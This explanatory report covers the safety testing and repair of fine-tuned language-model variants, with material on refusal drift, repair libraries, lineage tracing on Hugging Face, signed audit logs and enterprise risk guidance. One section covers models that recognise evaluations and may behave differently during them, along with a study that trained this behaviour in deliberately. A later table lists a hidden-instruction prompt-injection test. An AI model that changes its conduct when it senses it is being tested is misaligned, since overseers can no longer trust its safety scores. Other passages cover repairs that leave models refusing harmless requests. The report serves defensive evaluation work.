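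Unlike most companies that fine-tune a model for their own use, OpenAI was updating a consumer product with reinforcement learning on user feedback. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on contracts has no such reward signal, though a shop that trains on its highest-rated support chats might reproduce the problem. The case can't show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes sycophancy, and OpenAI didn't give the size of the increase in HH in either of its two accounts. OpenAI also had 500 million weekly users, and complaints came at once. A company with 300 users might not notice the same fault for months, so it has more reason to look for it before release.

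### When a model recognises the test

Even a test of the right behaviour can mislead if the model acts differently when it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

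*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an internal audit in which Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to check whether a model's awareness that it might be in a test affects what it does. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 made. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the safety scores for the effect.

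Other evidence is mixed. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator refused to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often said it suspected it was being tested.

Researchers know very little about how a company's fine-tuning affects whether a model recognises a test or behaves differently during one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that recognising a test depended mainly on instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and less on size. Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning, so a company's further training could plausibly strengthen or weaken this ability. Kaplan describes an experiment in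 which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Neither study measured what happens after ordinary training on support chats or contracts.

A company can look for warning signs by testing both the base model and the variant on standard benchmark prompts and on harmful requests written to resemble its real customer conversations. Suppose the base model complies with 4% of the benchmark prompts and 6% of the realistic requests, while the variant complies with 4% and 14%. The variant may be recognising the benchmark, or its training may have weakened refusals only in conversations like those it learned from. In either case, the 4% result isn't enough to justify releasing it. Hua and colleagues could distinguish these explanations more directly by adjusting the model's internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users, which requires access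 to the weights.

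## SafeTune: what to do with a variant that fails

A company whose variant fails a safety test can block the release or try to repair the model. Some repairs take only seconds and restore many of the lost refusals, but they can damage the model's other abilities or make it refuse harmless requests. The company therefore has to treat a repaired model as a new variant and test it in full before deciding whether to release it.

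### Measuring the drift

SafeTune is a software library from Lexsi Labs, released in September 2026, that measures how far fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals and compares ways to restore them. It is free for research and audits, but commercial use needs a paid licence. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of repair methods typically tested them on their own damaged models with their own judges. A company with a failed variant couldn't tell from those results which method to try.

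To demonstrate the library, the team fine-tuned four models on maths, code and Dolly's everyday instructions, and also fine-tuned the two Llama models on medical and legal data. This produced 16 fine-tuned models, each trained for one pass with the same LoRA settings. The safety score is the plain average of refusal rates on seven benchmarks, which together contain about 4,000 prompts that a model should refuse. The table shows the change in this score in percentage points.

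| Model (original refusal rate) | Maths | Code | Everyday instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (80.3%) | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (78.1%) | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B (70.1%) | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B (65.5%) | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code hardly affected Qwen but left the smaller Llama refusing only 13.6% of harmful prompts. Each figure comes from a single run, but that difference is far larger than the 9-point gap between seeds in the Canadian experiments.

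The medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of prompts on the HarmBench benchmark but 22.1% on AdvBench. Scoring may explain part of the gap. SafeTune uses a trained judge model for HarmBench, but for AdvBench it only checks whether the answer opens with a stock refusal phrase, so a refusal worded differently would count as unsafe. The average gives seven benchmarks equal weight, so a 50-point error on one moves it by about 7 points.

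The team also tested how well every variant followed instructions, and how well all but the Dolly variants solved problems in their own field, such as school maths or medical exam questions.

### What each kind of repair needs

| When the repair acts | What it changes | What the company needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training data | The data and a way to retrain | Selecting examples, then a full training run |
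| During training | How each step moves the weights | The data and control of the training code | Hours |
| After training, by patching or merging | The finished weights | The variant's weights and one or two reference models | Often under a minute |
| After training, by unlearning | The finished weights | The variant's weights, harmful answers to suppress and good ones to keep | Another training run |
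| While the model runs ("steering") | The model's internal activity | Access to that activity | Calibration, with no new checkpoint |

A customer of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can use only the first kind, because OpenAI keeps the weights and runs the training. A company that downloaded a finished variant from someone else has the weights but usually not the training data, so it has to start with a patch.

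### Choosing the data before training

Many developers mix safety examples into the task data. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make models less safe. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on seven tasks, and the variants gave harmful answers to 20.2% of test prompts on average. Adding one random example from the BeaverTails safety dataset for every 100 task examples raised the rate to 59.2%. Using random examples from another dataset, Aegis, instead lowered it from 20.2% to 7.5%. The researchers attribute the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails.

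Their method, DataRx, looks for the examples that a particular model most needs. It sends the model each harmful request in the safety dataset and compares the model's own answer with the dataset's refusal. Each answer gets a refusal score, based on whether the model's internal state is closer to its average state for 100 known refusals or for 100 known harmful answers. Then

priority = refusal score of the dataset's answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

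DataRx gives high priority to requests that the model would fulfil and low priority to those it already refuses. With BeaverTails examples chosen this way, the harmful rate fell to 13.7%, and task accuracy generally stayed within about 2 points. The comparison with random selection overstates DataRx's advantage, because DataRx selects only from examples that contain refusals. A simpler method that also kept only refusals, and balanced their topics, reached 27.9%, so removing bad examples probably accounts for much of the gain.

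Adding more safety examples also generally increased over-refusal. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that refused about a third of plain harmless requests after training on difficult harmful prompts alone. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks cut this to between 14% and 17%. On one benchmark, the success rate of real attacks rose only from 2.1% to 5.1%.

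A company can also leave out training examples that would cause drift. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects a subset that improves performance on the task while limiting how far the model's answers change on a set of reference prompts. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the variant's, the average probability of any unwanted kind of answer can rise by at most √(D/2). Keeping D below 0.0018 would therefore limit the rise to 3 percentage points on those prompts.

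In practice the method controls only an estimate of D, which it calculates as if training were one small step. It also has to compute a gradient for every candidate example. The team tested its effect on stereotypes, truthfulness and general skills, but not on refusals. In the medical experiment, the method cut the loss of truthfulness by almost half compared with random selection, but it cut the gain in medical accuracy by more than half.

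### Constraining the training itself

With control of the training code, a company can stop individual steps from undoing refusals. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes a method that first uses safety examples to find the directions in which weight changes most affect safety. When the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, the method removes the part of the task gradient that lies in those directions. Otherwise it leaves the gradient alone. For a single safety direction u, of length 1, and a task gradient g, the corrected gradient is

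g′ = g − (g · u)u

If g has 3 units working against safety along u and 4 units at right angles to it, training drops the 3 and keeps the 4. The model learns more slowly wherever the task needs the movement that the method removes. Seth and colleagues note that other researchers found safety and capability hard to separate in this way. Springer and colleagues argue that the task gradient changes direction during training, which is also a reason to repeat the check at every step.

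SafeGrad, a method of this type, did well in SafeTune's comparison. The legal version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 93.6% of harmful prompts when trained with SafeGrad and 51.9% without it. However, seven other methods that act during training barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and failed to transfer between model families, so a company shouldn't assume that a published method will work on its own model.

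The extra computing time can be modest. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) restrains changes to the tokens that matter most for safety, and its training run took 1,711 seconds instead of 1,071. The settings may need adjusting for each base model, though. In *Beyond Average Safety*, a degradation limit tuned for one starting model worked less well for a safer one, which probably needed a tighter limit.

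### Patching the finished weights

*SafeMERGE* (2025) repairs a variant by combining it with a safer model, which the company makes by fine-tuning the original model on a small set of safety examples. The method checks whether task training moved the weights in each layer of the variant out of line with the changes that safety training had made. It blends the layers that fail this check with the same layers of the safer model and leaves the others unchanged.

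Seth and colleagues tried this on a clinical assistant, a version of Llama-3.2-3B trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Fine-tuning had lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. The merge raised the rate to 72.0% and slightly improved the medical exam score. It took 4.3 seconds, not counting the time to make the safer model or test the result. The merge recovered only about half the loss, so a release gate that allowed a 3-point decline would still block the assistant.

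Task arithmetic is simpler and changes every layer:

patched weights = variant + α × (safer model − original model)

With α set to 0.2, this also raised the HarmBench refusal rate to 72.0%. When the team applied the patch at full strength in another run, the refusal rate fell to 13.5% and the exam score dropped to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Unlearning trains the finished variant to make chosen harmful answers less likely. One such method raised the refusal rate of the smaller Llama's code variant from 13.6% to 99.1%. The original model refused only 78.1%, so the repaired variant may refuse too much. SafeTune can measure refusals of harmless prompts, but its comparison of repairs doesn't include that measurement.

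### Why refusals alone can mislead

One patch in SafeTune, called SCRUB, has no component that protects the model's abilities. Applying it to the maths version of Llama-3.1-8B reduced the school maths score to zero. A company that tested only refusals could have released the model without noticing. SafeGrad left the same model's maths score 8.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning did, so making a model safer doesn't always make it less capable.

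A repair can also make a model less capable and less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports a test of SafeLoRA on a version of Qwen3-8B trained on science questions. The setting that best preserved accuracy still lowered it from 77.7% to 75.9% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.7% to 9.7%. Even the safest setting gave 6.6% harmful answers, and it cut accuracy to 67.8%. The same method improved both scores for a maths version of Qwen3-4B.

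Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its worst fault did not show up in general tests. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on a fair-lending test, the share of responses that justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. After a patch and steering, the model refused 97.5% of harmful requests and made better lending decisions than before the repair, but 83.3% of its fair-lending responses still contained such justifications.

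A bank should block that model despite its excellent general refusal score. All the fair-lending percentages match fractions with a denominator of 24, which suggests that the test had very few prompts.

### Deploy, block or patch

*Safety Direction Adapter*, a November 2026 study from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, considers companies that download someone else's fine-tuned model and can't repeat its safety training. Such a company can deploy the model as it is, block it, or patch it before deciding. The researchers designed a small adapter that a company makes once from an original model and attaches to any variant of it.

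To make the adapter, they subtract the model's average internal state after harmless prompts from its average state after harmful ones. This gives a safety direction, v, which they scale to length 1. The adapter then changes a weight matrix W to

W + λv(vᵀW)

This multiplies the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the output perpendicular to v unchanged. With λ at 0.2, the output along v becomes 20% stronger. Finding the direction for a small model took one to two minutes on a single graphics processor.

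The researchers started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. A keyword filter reduced these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each description covered the task, training method, data and safety, and the researchers reviewed the best-documented candidates by hand. They kept 14 models from two families, including the two originals. The table gives average scores out of 100, where higher is always better.

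| | Llama: original | Llama: variants | Llama: patched | Qwen: original | Qwen: variants | Qwen: patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resisting cyber misuse | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

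The patch more than restored the Llama variants' resistance to harmful requests. One of those eight variants is the pretrained model, which never had the original's safety training to lose. Excluding that model reduces the average loss before patching from 4.9 points to 3.1.

The Qwen variants' main fault was refusing harmless requests, and the patch made that slightly worse. A company has to know how a variant failed before it chooses a repair, because strengthening refusals doesn't fix a model that already refuses too much. A stronger version of the patch raised the Qwen variants' resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points but left them answering only 4.6% of harmless requests.

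Three Llama variants' overall scores fell after patching, which the averages don't show. Small differences are uncertain because the study's three judge models all agreed on only 22.4% of answers. For some groups of models, using a single judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss.

SafeTune recommends measuring each model with and without the patch before deploying or blocking it, at least where the stakes are high. It accepts an untested patch as a stopgap for less important uses, but that exception is hard to defend because the patch made three of eight variants worse.

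### Testing the repaired model

After patching a variant, the company needs to repeat every test in its release gate, not only the one the variant failed. In the clinical case, a patch called RESTA raised the refusal rate on HarmBench from 57.5% to 60.0% but lowered it on AdvBench from 81.5% to 76.5%.

It should also compare the result with the original model, because almost any repair looks good next to a badly damaged variant. Task arithmetic raised the refusal rate of the smaller Llama's code variant from 13.6% to 68.0%, which was still 10 points below the original model's rate.

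SafeTune can package a repaired model as a numbered version, release it only if it meets set thresholds, and restore an earlier version. If the repair is a detachable adapter, the company must also check that the adapter is attached, because without it customers get the variant that failed. An adapter applied with its sign reversed can weaken the variant's refusals further.

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) describe safety repair as a recurring problem because companies keep updating their variants. They propose a safety adapter that developers can reuse across tasks within a model family. Seth and colleagues leave open whether SafeTune's repairs survive another round of fine-tuning.

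Repairing a model against a benchmark makes that benchmark unreliable as a release gate, at least for the prompts used in the repair. The Japanese team built its patches from about 60% of each benchmark's prompts and scored them on the rest. This is much better than reusing the same prompts, but both parts share the same style and topics, so the scores don't measure how well the patches work on other kinds of requests.

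Drawing repair data from outside the benchmarks may even help. For two variants with poor results, the researchers built the patch with Alpaca instructions instead of the benchmarks' harmless prompts. The change in the overall score rose from −1.8 to +0.5 points for one variant and from +0.2 to +2.8 for the other.

Choosing the best of several repairs favors lucky test results, just as choosing the best of several training runs does. Suppose a company tries 20 repair settings, all of which leave the true harmful rate at 5%, and tests each on 440 prompts. The lowest measured rate would be about 3% if the measurement errors were independent, and somewhat higher if sharing prompts made those errors correlated.

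The hypothetical bank whose adapter failed on fraud could write 800 new fraud prompts, give 400 to the repair team and keep the other 400 hidden for the gate. It should put all the prompts about one type of scam in the same half, so that the gate doesn't contain paraphrases of requests the team has already fixed. After a failure, the team should learn the overall rate but not see the hidden prompts. The team can still tune against the rate to some extent, so the bank should limit the number of attempts and write new prompts when the attempts run out.

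## Hugging Face: tracing where a variant came from

Hugging Face, the largest public registry of AI models, lets publishers name the model they started from but doesn't require it, and about three quarters of its entries have no usable base-model information. A company needs that information to know which weights a test result belongs to and to find every variant affected by a flaw in a base model. Researchers can sometimes identify a missing base model afterwards, but a company that fine-tunes models will do much better by keeping its own records from the start.

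### What the registry records

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which holds its files and their history. The files usually include the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's structure, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Each change creates a commit, a snapshot with its own identifier. A company that records the identifier can later fetch the same files, provided the publisher hasn't deleted them.

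According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, publishers can add a "base_model" field to a model's card, and the website uses it to link a variant to its parent and draw a family tree. The site distinguishes four relationships: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version (a copy compressed by storing each weight less precisely). Publishers can state the relationship themselves or let the site infer it. Another field links to a newer version of the same model.

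The base_model field gives the name of the parent model's repository but not the specific commit. If a maker replaces a model's weights in March, variants trained in February and April will list the same parent even though they started from different weights.

All of this is optional. Hugging Face tells publishers in its course that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Even large companies leave the base model field empty. A Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, filled it in for an NVIDIA model in *Add base model metadata* and for an IBM model in *add base model metadata*.

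### How descent gets lost

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found usable base-model information for only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked it. Models trained from scratch, which have no parent, can explain few of the gaps, because Lan and colleagues count 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned derivatives. The information can also be wrong, because users often copy it from other repositories.

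The text of a card sometimes names the parent when the field doesn't. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple program that lists the model names in a card in order of appearance. The list included the correct base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases, nearly always first. The researchers already knew the parent in all these cases, so the program would probably do worse on poorly documented models.

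Safety information is scarce too. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components, sources and documentation. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. Every list had the required fields, but entries for limitations and safety risks were often weak or missing. A company that checks only whether a supplier's list is valid could therefore accept one that has no safety information.

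Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so a merged model has several parents. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) points out that a graph with merges is not a tree. Someone tracing a flaw has to trace back through every parent, and a registry that records only one loses the others. Compressed copies can also lose their link to the original. Hugging Face suggests that publishers put these copies in separate repositories and link them through the base_model field. If a publisher forgets the field, the copy looks like an unrelated model.

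These gaps add up over a chain of changes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, a second merges the result with another model, a third fine-tunes the merge, and a fourth compresses it. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of recording the parent, only 41% of such chains will have complete records.

### What publishers and users report

For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in software on GitHub how they deal with this. They emailed a random sample of contributors in April and May 2026, then added people active in the previous six months. Only about 7% of the publishers and 5% of the users replied, so the survey's percentages are rough and may overrepresent people who care about documentation.

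Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users had managed to trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. The table shows the obstacles they reported.

| Obstacle | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across websites and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Variants not clearly linked to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
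| No standard format | 34.0% | 27.4% |
| Inconsistent names | 26.0% | 23.2% |

To verify a base model, most publishers relied on the site's tags and model cards, and only 24.0% inspected the weights or audited the model by hand. When they suspected a flaw in a parent model, both groups relied more on testing their own models' behaviour than on tracing dependencies. Testing works for a company with one variant, but a company with forty first has to know which ones to test.

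Publishers and users ranked the remedies differently. Publishers put standard naming rules first and enforced version numbers second. One publisher hoped clear names would let them "stop bugging my coworkers" about where the latest weights were. Users put a mandatory model-card template first, disclosure of parent models second, and naming rules third.

Among publishers, 60% expected developers to resist a mandatory standard format for AI bills of materials, and 32% expected resistance to tools that generate them. One respondent compared tracking every data source to "trying to count every grain of sand on a beach". Publishers on a public site would keep these records mostly for other people's benefit, whereas a company that both trains and uses a variant benefits itself, so it has more reason to require them.

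### Recovering a missing parent

Classifiers can predict some of a model's missing information from its other files. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes SemFin, a method that trains classifiers on repository tags and the names of settings in configuration files. SemFin predicted a model's type with 97.7% accuracy and its task label with 91.3%. It can also predict whether a variant came from fine-tuning, merging or compression, but it doesn't identify an unknown parent model.

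After SemFin filled in the missing methods, the number of chains the researchers could trace more than quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. They call this a 75.9% expansion, but that figure is the share of the final total that could not be traced before. Many merges that had seemed to stand alone turned out to belong to longer chains.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer the parent without seeing any weights. Fine-tuning on a task makes the task's example answers more probable, and later variants partly inherit the increase. For each pair of models, the method measures how much more or less probable the second model finds the examples for each task. It then scores the first model as a possible parent:

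score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall)

A true parent should differ from its child on only one task. Suppose a developer trains a base model on maths and then trains the result on translation. Compared with the maths model, the final model is 0.5 higher on translation and almost unchanged on maths, which gives a score of 0.5. Compared with the base model, it is 0.8 higher on maths and 0.5 higher on translation, so the score is only 0.3. The method correctly selects the maths model as the parent. It then selects the tree with the highest total score.

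When the researchers had the actual training examples, this method found the right parent for 74.0% of models. With similar examples that the models hadn't been trained on, accuracy fell to 55.8%, only a little better than the 50.7% from a simpler comparison of outputs. Both tests assumed that the researchers knew the original base model and the possible tasks, and that no generation was missing from the set.

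Access to the weights makes tracing much easier. In the same small test trees, comparing the distance between models' weights identified every parent–child pair, but not which model was the parent. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks a claimed relationship by testing whether the change in weights between two models matches the change in their answers.

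| Method | Access needed | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemFin | Configuration file and tags | 97.7% accuracy for model type, 91.3% for task label | Doesn't identify an unknown parent |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities of chosen answers | Right parent for 55.8% to 74.0% of models | Can't handle merges |
| Distance between weights | Weights of every model | All links in the test trees | Doesn't show direction |
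| Shang and colleagues | Both models' weights and the parent's starting weights | Accepted 97% to 99% of true relationships and 1% to 2% of false ones, for Llama and Qwen models | Heavy pruning (removing weights) weakens it |

The error rates in the last row are low enough to check a supplier's claim about a particular parent, but not to search the whole registry. If a company compared a variant with 1,000 unrelated models at a false-positive rate of 2%, it would expect 20 false matches. The evidence also weakens with each generation. In tests on image classifiers, similarity scores were typically 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents, and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents.

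### Tying a test result to exact weights

A company can avoid this guesswork by recording a cryptographic hash of each file when it creates a variant. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. If a test report includes the hashes of the base model and adapter, anyone with those files can check whether the results apply to them.

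A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the files. The publisher signs with a private key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a manifest, a list of the model's files with their hashes. The manifest can include the configuration and tokenizer as well as the weights, so verification fails if anyone replaces one of them. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025.

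A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, or that its publisher named the right parent. For that, a company also needs signed statements about the training and testing. *Atlas* (2025) proposes that each party in a model's production sign a statement about the step it performed. Each statement includes the hashes of the statements for its inputs, so a checker can follow the chain back from the deployed model to the training data. The same approach can link a safety report to the variant, the test prompts and the judge model.

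*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) extends this to human decisions. It proposes an append-only log, where people and programs can add entries but never change old ones. Software records each training run, evaluation and deployment, while people record approvals, waivers and the reasons for them. The log could also enforce a release gate by requiring an approval before any deployment.

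Each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

new hash = SHA-256(new entry + previous hash)

SHA-256 is a standard way of calculating hashes. If someone later changes a failed score to a pass, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Ojewale and colleagues write that checking the chain also reveals whether anyone has cut the log short, but a simple chain can't do this by itself, because the remaining entries still match after someone deletes the latest ones. Someone who controls the entire log could also rewrite an entry and recalculate every later hash. To guard against both, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party or use a public transparency log, which *Sentry* (2025) describes as a record of signers' identities and signatures that anyone can check.

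The proposal includes a working software library, but only as a demonstration. It cautions that a log shows the order of events but doesn't establish what caused a harm. If a customer receives bad mortgage advice, the bank can use the log to find out which model and prompt were running, but it still has to investigate why the model gave that answer.

### A registry entry for the bank

Suppose the hypothetical bank retrains its customer-service adapter after the failure on fraud requests, and the new version passes. The new version's registry entry could look like this, with all values invented and hashes shortened.

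| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variant | Support adapter 14; versions 12 and 13 failed on fraud |
| Base model | Open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters, commit 7f3c, manifest hash 91ab |
| Training data | Support chats up to September 30, 2026, personal data removed, snapshot hash c20e |
| Training settings | LoRA, two passes, seed 7, training code commit 44d1 |
| Adapter | Hash e85b |
| Running settings | 4-bit compression, temperature 0.3, reasoning off |
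| Prompt, filters and tools | System prompt 9, input and output filters 4, read-only access to branch opening hours |
| Tests | Test suite 6, judge model version and instructions, average of three runs |
| Harmful compliance, general | 2.0% → 2.6% on 1,000 prompts, upper limit of the rise 1.4 points |
| Harmful compliance, fraud | 3.0% → 3.5% on 400 hidden prompts, upper limit 1.8 points |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 5.0% → 5.5% on 400 prompts, upper limit 1.9 points |
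| Decision | Approved by the head of model risk on November 12, 2026, for retail customers writing in English |
| Deployments | Mobile app from November 16; website from November 23 |
| Expiry | May 12, 2027, or any change to the model, settings, prompt, filters or tools |

The upper limits are all below the bank's 3-point margin. They assume that few prompts changed result between the base model and the variant, as in the bank's earlier tests. The entry includes the failed versions because a pass on the third attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first. It identifies the adapter and base model separately because the same adapter could behave differently on another base model.

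The expiry date forces a review even if the bank changes nothing, because customers may start using the assistant in new ways. If the bank adds a tool for freezing cards, the approval ends immediately, even though the weights are the same. The entry would also help the bank meet any legal duty to keep records. The bank should store the prompts and full answers elsewhere, with tighter access, because the answers from a failed fraud test contain usable instructions for fraud.

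### Following a flaw to every deployment

Suppose a researcher discovers that commit 7f3c of the base model outputs instructions for stealing one-time passcodes when a request looks like a software test. The bank searches its registry for variants made from that commit, then for models made from those variants, and so on until it finds no more.

| Model | Connection to the flawed base model | Deployments |
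|---|---|---|
| Support adapter 14 | Fine-tuned from it | Mobile app, website |
| Complaints adapter 3 | Fine-tuned from it | Staff tool |
| Multilingual complaints model | Merge of complaints adapter 3, applied to its base model, with a translation model | Call centre |
| Tablet complaints model | Compressed copy of the multilingual model | Branch tablets |

A search for direct descendants would find only the first two models and miss the call centre and the tablets. The bank would also miss them if its registry listed only the translation model as the parent of the merge.

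The bank then tests all four models on the new attack, each with the prompt and filters it uses in practice. Fine-tuning may have weakened the flaw or made it worse, so descent alone doesn't show how vulnerable a model is. Descent is still a good reason to restrict a model until the tests are done. Ogawa and colleagues cite a finding by Tan and colleagues that attacks designed against a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than attacks designed against unrelated models.

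Restoring an older version of the support adapter won't help if the bank trained that version from the same commit. If the maker releases a corrected base model, the bank has to retrain its adapters on it, or at least test the old adapters with it. Either way, the bank gets new variants, which have to pass the full release gate.

A supplier's model is harder to trace. If the bank can only send it prompts, it can run the new attack but can't check the weights. A method that finds the right parent about 56% of the time isn't accurate enough to rule the model out. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies exchange signed pointers, which contain references to entries in each other's logs, hashes, and a few non-confidential details. The bank could then confirm which base model the supplier recorded without seeing the supplier's data. It should ask for these pointers in its contract with the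 supplier.

### When the maker changes a closed model

The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers can't calculate a hash of them. Two tests of a model with the same name may therefore not be tests of the same system, which *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls the versioning problem. OpenAI hasn't always announced changes to ChatGPT. GPT-4o had three dated versions at the time of the paper, and a customer who asked for "GPT-4o" without a date could be moved to another version when the default changed.

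The differences between versions can be large. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60% between each model's March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the full comparison, because OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5.

Choosing a dated version helps, but the provider may still change the hidden system prompt, the filters or the hardware. For reliable comparisons, a provider would have to let customers select an exact version, keep it available for a reasonable period, and give them reason to trust that it hasn't changed. Michaelov's team knew of no provider that offered all of this. Open weights avoid most of the problem, provided the customer keeps a copy and records the software and hardware used to run it.

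A company that depends on a closed model should record the dated version and the day of each test. It can also run a fixed set of prompts every week and repeat the full safety test if the results change by more than they usually vary between identical runs. This won't catch every change, particularly in rare behaviour, so the contract should require notice of updates. The company should also choose and test a replacement before the maker withdraws the version in use.

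### Why software version numbers mislead

The version numbers that many publishers want come from software. In semantic versioning, a change from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 means a small fix, 2.4.0 means new features that don't break existing uses, and 3.0.0 means something may break. The system works reasonably well because developers can specify how a program's functions should behave and check whether an update still meets that specification.

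Nobody has a comparable specification for everything a language model might answer. In the Canadian experiments, changing only the random seed altered a variant's safety score. If the bank retrains its adapter with another seed, a developer might still call the result 2.3.2, since the data and settings are the same. A large change to the training code would look like a major update but might not affect safety. Michaelov and colleagues warn that even new pretraining data from similar sources can change a model's behaviour abruptly.

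Enforced version numbers would still reduce confusion about which file is newer, as the publishers in the survey hoped. A company can use the first number for changes that a developer can verify, such as a new input format or a different set of tools. It shouldn't shorten the safety test because the number changed only slightly. A plain counter or a date, like the ones OpenAI used for GPT-4o, is safer because it doesn't imply that the new model behaves like the old one.

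## NVIDIA, Microsoft and bank supervisors: which variants need which tests

A company that retrains dozens of variants every month has to decide how much to test each new version. *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*, which NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October 2026, can help it decide what to test for. American bank supervisors have long had guidance on who should check a model and when, although in April 2026 they excluded generative AI from it. A rough budget helps the company decide where to save money. Under ordinary assumptions, automated tests are cheap and human review is expensive, so the company should first have reviewers read fewer answers from low-stakes variants.

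### What NVIDIA and Microsoft advise

A closed model usually comes with filters and monitoring that its provider runs, while an open-weight model often comes without them. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, reports that NVIDIA and Microsoft warn that organisations running open models may have to supply those controls themselves. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, lists access controls, usage monitoring and safeguards against inappropriate content among the company's new responsibilities. The model's maker can do little after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that an open release is difficult or impossible to reverse, and that decentralised copying makes it hard to track where the model goes.

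The guidance sorts risks into five categories and 30 narrower types. The table pairs each category with a test that the hypothetical bank could run on its customer-service adapter.

| Category in the guidance | A possible test for the bank |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Hide an instruction in a pasted document and check whether the assistant obeys it |
| Data protection | Ask, as one customer, for another customer's details |
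| Content | Ask for help with fraud |
| Human and AI interaction | Describe an unwise investment with enthusiasm and check whether the assistant still warns against it |
| Bias | Ask the same question about a loan for customers of different sexes or religions |

The bank's first release gate covered only the content row and refusals of harmless questions. Fine-tuned models have also failed in other rows, as in the booking-service leaks and the biased loan decisions.

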